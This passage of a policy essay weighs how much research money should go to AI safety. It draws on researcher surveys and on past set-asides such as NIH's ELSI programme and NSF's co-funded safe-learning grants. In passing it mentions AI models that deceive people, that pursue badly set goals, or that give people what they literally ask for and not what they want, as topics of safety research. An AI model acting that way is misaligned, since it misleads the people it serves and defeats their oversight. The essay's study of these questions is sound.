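Some failures appear only in capable systems, so some researchers argue that strictly separating safety from capabilities research would exclude good safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require new capabilities, and that safety researchers can study the capable systems others build. This is a strong reply for universities, which could rarely afford to build such systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of systems.

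The reply is weaker for research that improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that pre-training makes models more accurate and more robust. A funder that rejected any research with a large effect on capabilities would reject such work even if it made systems much safer.

The overlap between safety and capabilities research can help safety methods get adopted. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt human feedback because it improved their products, whereas they may never use a safety method that makes a chatbot less useful. But it is harder to justify spending reserved public money on research that companies have reason to fund themselves. If a third of funding were reserved for safety, this research could be excluded from that third and still compete for the other two thirds. A funder that could not decide might count disputed projects separately, reporting,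 for example, 20% for clear safety research and another 13% for work that could be classified as either.

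## Surveys of AI researchers

In four surveys of AI researchers since 2021, about seven in ten respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These answers are opinions about what society should do, whereas grants and papers show how researchers used the money they had. The surveys give little indication of how much more to spend on safety, although people often cite them as support for a large increase.

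### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from October 2023. AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published the year before at any of five large conferences or in one journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. Of these people, 2,778 (15%) answered. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, got the question on safety research.

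AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

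| Round | Respondents | Want more safety research | Want the same or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% | 53% |
| 2022 | 738 | Slightly under 70% | Slightly over 30% |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,329 answered this question | 70% | 30% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 28% |

The last column is the remainder. The rise from 70% to 72% could be due to chance, since the 2023 figure alone has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

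Nearly all of the change came between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 round took place a few months before ChatGPT's release. The change can't be due to a new definition, because AI Impacts kept the old wording and gave it to some respondents in 2023. The first two rounds covered only researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from those two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

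In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 524 machine learning researchers a similar question, and 68% wanted safety to have more priority. They compared this with the 47% from 2016 and warned that different definitions of safety might explain the gap. Their definition covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what the operator intends, but did not mention existential risk. AI Impacts later found almost the same rise with an unchanged definition, so most of the increase was probably real.

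### More, but how much more?

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Zhang and colleagues asked how much it should be prioritised "relative to today", on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Neither group asked for a percentage, so neither result shows support for the one-third proposal or any other share.

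The answers also depend on how much of the money respondents think safety gets now. A researcher who thinks safety gets 2% and wants 4% will answer "more", as will one who thinks it gets 2% and wants a third. A researcher who also wants a third, but wrongly believes that safety already gets 40%, will answer "less". The answers to these surveys don't show which of these views a respondent holds.

Some evidence suggests that respondents don't track the current level of safety research very closely. The safety share of papers at ten leading conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, yet slightly more researchers wanted more safety research at the end of 2024 than before. If they had a fixed target and kept track of progress towards it, fewer should have wanted more, unless the target was still far off.

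Their targets may have risen instead. According to Portfolio, the median respondent's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The year by which respondents collectively gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Someone who expects more danger sooner could reasonably want a larger safety effort than a year earlier, even if the effort had grown.

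The terms "society" and "prioritise" are also vague. A respondent may want companies to do more safety research but be content with what universities do, or may be thinking of regulators' attention rather than money. A university that cited the 70% to support its own budget would be assuming that respondents meant universities.

A survey could ask what percentage of AI research money should go to safety, but the answers might depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. Their own respondents expected machines to be able to do all *tasks* about 70 years before all *occupations*, although the two seem nearly the same. If a funding question mentioned "one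 third" as an example, respondents would probably give answers near a third. A careful survey would tell some respondents the current share, how it is defined and the total funding, give others no figure, and ask both groups how they would divide $100 million.

### What counted as safety research

Grace and colleagues defined safety research as AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. They excluded risk reduction that already results from greater capability, which is close to the standard Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for judging research. Their examples were safety-motivated interpretability, long-term existential risk, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. Their definition therefore covers safety in the broad sense,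 plus policy research.

The 2023 survey also tested whether the definition of safety research affected the answers. A random group of respondents saw one more example at the end of the list, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. Their support for safety research did not differ significantly from that of the other respondents, but one extra example is a weak test. A definition that described only alignment and control might have produced a different result.

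In a 2023 survey, AI researchers read a summary of Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, perhaps because they expected little progress on it yet. These answers suggest that support for safety research in general does not necessarily mean support for narrow safety research now.

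### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Critics of these surveys usually point to low response rates. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

With 15% of those contacted answering and 70% of respondents wanting more safety research, a majority of everyone contacted would still want more unless support among non-respondents was below about 46%. For the 2024 round, which 10% answered, the threshold is about 48%. A 24-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would be large, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

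AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offered $50 after a trial in which the paid group responded at a much higher rate. Both precautions should have brought in people with no particular interest in AI risk. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, people indifferent to AI risk could still have been less likely to respond. The majority is probably real, but the exact figure of 70% is less reliable.

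Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. This matters less for a question about university budgets than it would for a forecast of AI progress.

Respondents also have an interest in how research money is divided, although it isn't obvious which division would benefit them. Few of them worked mainly on safety, at least as Silva and Oduro define it, since under 1% of conference papers in 2021 and 2022 were on the subject. Moving money to safety would therefore leave most of them competing for less. The question didn't mention this, which makes their support less impressive. But many researchers in robustness or interpretability could also expect to qualify for any new safety money under the question's broad definition.

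Answers about the pace of AI progress hint at what respondents would give up for safety. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. If 70% wanted more safety research and only 35% wanted slower progress, then at least 35% of respondents, and at least half of those who wanted more safety research, wanted it without a slowdown. Many of them would presumably prefer Frank Hutter's approach of adding money for trustworthy AI to taking it from capabilities research. The results were similar in 2024, when 34% wanted slower progress and 34% wanted faster.

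Researchers' views may have changed since the AI Impacts survey. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, and the poll followed the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared for humanity's survival. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress worldwide. A researcher could want to slow those models and still want more money for capabilities research at universities.

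### Which risks, and which research

Researchers who agree that safety research deserves more support differ on which risks concern them. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. According to the article, the two results are compatible because a person can take a remote catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something else.

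A panel of experts was just as divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random picks would have given each area 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice as many votes as it would have by chance.

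These results do not directly show how to divide a research budget. The spread of false information may call for rules on social media more than for new algorithms, while alignment is mostly a research problem. Still, the results make it risky for a funder to treat the 72% as a mandate for alignment research in particular.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked specialists the narrower question of which safety research is most promising. In its *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, academia and civil society rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical reliability and security research, grouped into 20 categories. IAPS intended the ranking to guide investment. The most promising work centred on early warning and monitoring of AI risks. According to the survey's conference abstract, the best-rated areas included tests for specific dangerous capabilities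 (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks), the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents.

The specialists rated tests for dangerous capabilities among the best research areas, but few papers in either conference count are about them. Interpretability is the largest subfield in both counts.

The ranking is a limited guide to spending. Only 53 specialists took part, and each rated a subset of the areas. If each had rated 20, an average area would have had about ten ratings, too few to separate neighbours in the list reliably. High scores for importance and tractability also don't show how much money an area can use, since a promising problem might need only three good people. Specialists may favour the areas they know, which are often the ones they work in. Some of the favoured research would also help developers. For example, work on scaling laws, which describe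 how performance grows with a model's size, can help people foresee dangerous abilities but can also help companies plan their next model. And because IAPS asked only about safety and security research, its results can't show how to divide a budget between safety and capabilities.

### What researchers say and what they publish

The AI Impacts surveys and the conference counts cover much the same community, so researchers' opinions can be compared with what they publish. In 2022, slightly under 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, but safety made up 0.7% of papers at the ten conferences in 2021 and 2022. By 2024, safety's share of papers had risen to 4.0%, while opinion had barely changed.

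This does not make the respondents insincere, because they said what society should do, not what they planned to do themselves. A computer vision specialist can sensibly think that someone else is better placed to study oversight. Approval was already widespread before the papers appeared, which suggests that a lack of approval was not what held the field back.

Wide approval means that a funder would probably meet little opposition in principle to a larger safety programme, but it doesn't show that enough good applicants would come forward. It would be more useful to ask researchers whether they would move their next project to safety for a grant of the same size and, if not, how much larger the grant would have to be.

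## Programmes that reserved or co-funded money for safety

Governments have paid for research on the risks of a new technology before. In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's budget would pay for studies of its effects on society. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began in 1990 and has run for more than 35 years. It is the longest-running example of a reserved share described here, although the work it funds is closer to AI governance than to alignment or robustness.

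### Five per cent of the genome budget

ELSI began with 3% of the NIH genome centre's budget and reached 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, gave 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing for having set nothing aside.

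In 1993 Congress wrote the NIH share into law. The current text of *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, published by FindLaw, requires the director of the genome institute to set aside "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for the institute's general purpose. The director may go below 5% in a year when too few proposals meet the standards of peer review, but must certify this to two committees of Congress. A similar clause would address much of the concern that a fixed share for AI safety would force agencies to fund weak proposals.

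It is less clear which total the 5% applies to. The law includes planning, training and public communication in the institute's general purpose, but NIH's figures compare ELSI spending with the extramural research budget, which pays for work at outside institutions. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) also describes the requirement as 5% of the extramural budget, or $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023. Using this smaller total makes the minimum easier to meet, although the institute also has its own bioethics staff, who might count towards the minimum if the larger total were used.

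Dolan and colleagues give the budgets for four recent years. The column for the minimum is 5% of the extramural budget.

| Fiscal year | Extramural research budget | Minimum | ELSI budget | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391m | $19.6m | $21m | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $405m | $20.3m | $21m | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $430m | $21.5m | $22m | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $437m | $21.9m | $23m | 5.3% |

In practice, NIH has kept ELSI's share at roughly the minimum, and it is still about 5%. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna 1995) reports that Watson once suggested the share could rise to 10% by 1996. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's advisory group in 1996, called the division between 95% for sequencing and 5% for social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" Gillian Hadfield said that at least a third of AI research money should go to safety,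 but if funders behaved as NIH has, safety would receive no more than that.

### What the money bought

In 1997 NIH and the Department of Energy appointed a group, ERPEG, to review their ELSI grants. Its report, *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), found that by the end of fiscal year 1999 NIH had spent more than $58 million on over 190 projects, at roughly $300,000 each, and the Department of Energy had spent about $18.2 million on over 95, at just under $200,000 each.

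The projects covered privacy and discrimination, the use of genetic tests in medicine, the ethics of genetic research, and education. The education money paid for school curricula, television series and videos, much of which would not count as research under a strict definition. The law mentions only "ethical and legal issues", so the programme's managers interpreted their remit broadly. A funder that reserved money for AI safety would have to decide whether to count educational work, such as a television series about AI.

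By 2020 about 18% of the ELSI budget, or $4 million, went to training, including three programmes for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Researchers chose the topics for 68% of the budget, and NIH staff chose them for the rest. A funder that reserves a share of its budget can therefore issue both broad and narrow calls for proposals.

ERPEG acknowledged that some early projects did little more than identify issues and start discussions. The programme did better when it chose a specific problem and paid several groups to work on it. In 1991 NIH asked for proposals on screening people for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. It funded seven studies and brought the teams together regularly to share results and avoid duplication. Their findings formed the basis of an NIH conference in 1997, and professional bodies turned its recommendations into guidelines for doctors. This account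 comes from *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by Boyer and McEwen, who were programme directors at ELSI from the 1990s.

Claims about national policy are harder to judge. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with helping to produce the 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination. They also link it to the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, which had patented human genes, through an official advisory committee's report that used the research and became part of the evidence in the case. ELSI research probably helped bring about both outcomes, but the law came 18 years after the programme began, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the programme.

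In 1992 a House committee concluded that the programmes were designed mainly to support academic research, and recommended using part of the grant money for a commission that could advise on policy. AI funders face the same choice between funding research and funding policy advice, since a professor can show that a model is dangerous without having any power over its release.

### Who controlled the programme

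ELSI at first had an outside advisory group, which also set up task forces on insurance and genetic testing and developed policy proposals. The group's legal position was weak. Hanna pointed out in 1995 that six of its seven members were technically consultants whom the director of the genome centre could dismiss at will.

The weakness became clear a year later, when Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned in February 1996 and accused the centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an evaluation, which recommended restructuring the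 group. The remaining members resigned.

Accounts of this episode differ. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence, and note that the later advisory groups mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Boyer and McEwen managed the programme, and Dolan works at a centre that it funds. The agencies also appointed ERPEG. Most of the detailed evidence on ELSI therefore comes from people with ties to it, and relying on their favourable conclusions alone would be unwise.

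The dispute concerned advisers, while most of the money went to researchers through peer review. Researchers may have had more freedom, but the programme's place inside the genome project could still affect which questions they asked. Boyer and McEwen report an early complaint that the first list of research topics left out the question of whether the genome project deserved so much money. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ELSI paid too much attention to later social effects and too little to steering the science itself. A safety programme inside an AI budget could have the same gap if it funded work on making a system more reliable but no research on whether to build it.

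Being close to the scientists also had advantages for ELSI researchers. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human genome sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers objected that the donor might still be identified, which could expose both the donor and the donor's relatives to discrimination. The project then wrote new rules for recruiting donors and obtaining their consent. This probably slowed the work, but Boyer and McEwen say the scientists eventually accepted it as prudent. An outside commission might well have heard about the problem too late.

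Peer review also shaped the programme in unintended ways. ERPEG found many surveys and clinical studies but few legal, historical or philosophical analyses. It suspected that NIH's lengthy standard application form discouraged scholars in those fields. NIH also assembled a new panel for each round of ELSI research proposals, so reviewers had little chance to agree on what good interdisciplinary work looked like. An agency that reserved money for AI safety and sent the proposals to its usual panels might likewise fund the safety research that most resembles ordinary computer science.

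### Whether the genome money was additional

Much of the ELSI money seems to have paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. Dolan and colleagues say there was virtually no earlier literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. *Adapt or perish?* says the reserved share suddenly made NIH the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world. NIH would have found it hard to fund so much work by renaming existing grants, because few suitable ones existed.

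AI safety differs from ELSI in that researchers already do a great deal of work on robustness, interpretability and fairness with general grants. A funder could meet a modest target just by counting that work, so the money reserved for ELSI is weak evidence about what a fixed share would add to AI safety.

The ELSI money may also have displaced other bioethics research. Some scholars worried that it would draw their colleagues away from more pressing problems in medicine. One could test this by comparing the earlier and later publications of people who won ELSI grants in the 1990s with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. If the winners wrote more about genetics and less about, say, access to health care, then part of the growth in ELSI research came from researchers changing subject. ERPEG could not easily have done this, because neither agency had a system for tracking what researchers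 published after their grants ended.

Some scientists in the genome project resented ELSI because each dollar for it looked like a dollar less for sequencing. But the reserved share may have enlarged the whole budget. Watson later said that ELSI "kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Boyer and McEwen write that the project's planners had to address ethical concerns to secure billions of dollars from Congress. If the promise of 5% for ethics helped to win the other 95%, it sped up sequencing. A fixed share for safety could likewise speed up capabilities research, even if its supporters want to slow it, because a visible safety programme can make a large capabilities budget easier to defend.

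### Copies of the rule, and the dispute over nanotechnology

Other governments adopted similar shares. Dolan and colleagues report that in 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4% (about €7.6 million) of a €189 million genomics programme for social and ethical research. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have given such research 2–5%. The paper on geoengineering proposes 5% for independent research on the ethics of deliberately altering the climate. A one-third share would be more than six times the largest of these, so the precedents are weak evidence of how well a field could absorb it.

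The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on very small materials and devices. Its agencies reported how much they spent on research into environmental, health and safety risks, but the initiative did not reserve a fixed share for it. For fiscal year 2006, they reported $37.7 million, about 3% of the $1.3 billion total.

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the 119 projects behind that figure. It found that 22, with about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, which is like counting flood-prediction software as AI safety research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, used a stricter test and considered only about $13 million of the year's spending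 highly relevant to risk.

| Who counted | Risk research, fiscal 2006 | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies | $37.7m | 2.9% |
| The same, less the fifth rejected by the auditors | About $30m | 2.3% |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | About $13m | 1.0% |

Andrew Maynard, the group's chief science adviser, asked Congress for a minimum of 10%. Because of how the agencies counted, some of the increase could have come from more projects on cleaning up pollution. The auditors attributed the errors to poor guidance and a reporting system that handled projects with several aims badly, so even honest reporting can overstate a safety share. They found the errors by reading descriptions of individual projects, and a funder with a fixed-share rule could arrange the same check every year. Growth in the reported total would be evidence of more risk research only if the projects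 passed that check each year.

### A foundation pays a quarter

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF's programme on safe machine learning, used co-funding rather than a reserved share. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the planned $20 million as a grant to NSF, which was to distribute the money to researchers.

NSF's call for proposals offered smaller grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and larger ones of up to $1.5 million for up to four. NSF expected to make up to five smaller grants and four larger ones in each round. At the maximum sizes, these would total $10 million per round, half the planned total for the programme. Because researchers would spend each grant over several years, the programme's yearly spending was much lower than its yearly awards. With grants of the maximum size and length, spending would have been about $5.7 million a year while the two rounds overlapped.

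In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than planned, averaging about $1 million each. The money went to 15 institutions, all of them universities except for one university research institute. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the two projects that the University of Pennsylvania took part in, one of each size. Unlike AI Forge, the programme did not limit the number of proposals from each university.

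NSF alone chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, could observe the review and read the proposals and anonymized reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. This arrangement protected applicants from a donor's preferences better than a private grant would have. Some influence may have remained, since professors who hoped for later grants from Open Philanthropy knew that its staff could read their applications.

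Open Philanthropy also gave up control over what the projects studied. It classed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but most of the winning projects were about robots, self-driving cars, power grids and other automated systems. Judging by NSF's short descriptions, only two of the 11 were specifically about systems that generate text or other content. One, at Harvard, was to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. The other, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, was to develop tests of whether such systems met safety constraints.

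Methods developed for robots may prove useful for language models, so projects other than these two could also be valuable to someone worried about advanced AI. But a programme whose call describes what looks like narrow safety research can make awards that look much more like ordinary robustness research. Estimates of the narrow safety share should therefore use the awards rather than the calls where possible.

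### What the gift may have added

How much safety research Open Philanthropy's $5 million added depends on what NSF would have done without it.

| What NSF would have done without the gift | Programme without the gift | Added by the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Run no programme | $0 | $20m |
| Spent only its own $15m | $15m | $5m |
| Paid the full $20m itself | $20m | $0 |

In the last case the gift would have freed $5 million of NSF's money for other research. Internal budget plans from before the gift would show which case is closest to the truth. A donor could also ask for a written baseline before paying, such as a commitment that NSF will not cut its own safety spending below the previous year's level.

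Even the $20 million in the first case may be too high, because some winners could have won general grants for the same work. Suppose four of the 11 first-round projects would have done so. Funding them through the programme would then have freed about $4 million in NSF's general competitions. If an eighth of that went to other safety projects, the first round added about $7.4 million of safety research instead of $10.9 million.

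NSF could use its own records to estimate how much research the programme added. It could compare what applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off did over the next three years, since their proposals should be of similar quality. The programme added little if most of the unsuccessful applicants did the same research with other money, but a lot if they returned to other subjects. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although it would be cheap and would help show whether dedicated programmes work.

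The call had only two deadlines, the second in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. Researchers therefore could not apply to it again when their first-round grants ran out.

### Companies and governments as partners

NSF had made a similar arrangement with Amazon in 2019, when each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. Because Amazon supplied half the money, the programme depended more on its partner than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did on Open Philanthropy. Amazon also sold the kind of AI systems that the researchers might criticise. NSF again chose the projects, using peer review, but Amazon could still influence which problems with AI received a programme by offering money only for fairness research.

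Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked more closely with the academics it supports. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes projects that usually last four to six months, on topics that the institute and the researchers define together. AISI has worked with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on reducing deception by AI models, and with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on making models forget dangerous knowledge. It offers money or computing power case by case, so a university may cover most of a project's cost by paying its professor's salary. These projects can direct existing researchers towards safety, but they are too short to train new ones.

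The institute's Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with £15 million, is closer to NSF's co-funding. Its founding partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Some partners in such programmes give computing credits instead of cash. A university can't pay a student with credits, and the provider may value them at a list price far above its cost of supplying them. Any estimate of how much money reached universities should therefore list cash and credits separately.

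The Canadian government pays for the research programme of its national AI safety institute, which has two parts. CIFAR, a research organisation that also coordinates the country's AI strategy, runs the part in which researchers propose the projects. The National Research Council, a government body, handles projects that the government requests. This division could protect academic research from officials' short-term needs if the government does not move money between the two parts when budgets are tight.

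A company's promise to itself is much weaker than any of these arrangements. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received close to the promised share. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published the total amount of computing power or regular accounts of how it was used.

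### Reserved shares and co-funding compared

Reserving a share of a large budget for safety provides much more money than a gift. Five per cent of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI each year would have been about $40 million, four times what Safe Learning-Enabled Systems planned to award in a year. But broad safety research already received 10–15% of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate, so a 5% minimum would probably have changed nothing unless it applied only to narrow safety research.

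Legal protection seems to help a programme last. The 1993 law covered only NIH, where ELSI still runs. The Department of Energy's programme, which the law did not cover, ended when the project completed the first human genome sequence. The comparison is imperfect because the department's main reason for funding ELSI research ended at the same time. ELSI's minimum is a fixed share of a budget, so it falls whenever Congress cuts that budget.

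Co-funding is quicker to start than reserved funding because an agency and a donor can agree on it without a new law, and it suits a subject that may need attention for only a few years. But a co-funded programme is at risk if any partner leaves. The agency can cover the gap or shrink the programme if it loses a foundation that pays a quarter of the budget, but may have to close the programme if it loses a company that pays half.

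The threats to independence also differ. ELSI's advisers clashed with the agency whose science they were examining, while NSF's programmes had to guard against outside donors. Letting an agency with no stake in the science choose the projects would address the first problem, and excluding donors from the review addresses much of the second. A government could do both by reserving a share of every agency's AI budget and having a separate body award it. That body would need a way to learn what AI developers were building, or it might miss problems like the single donor's DNA.
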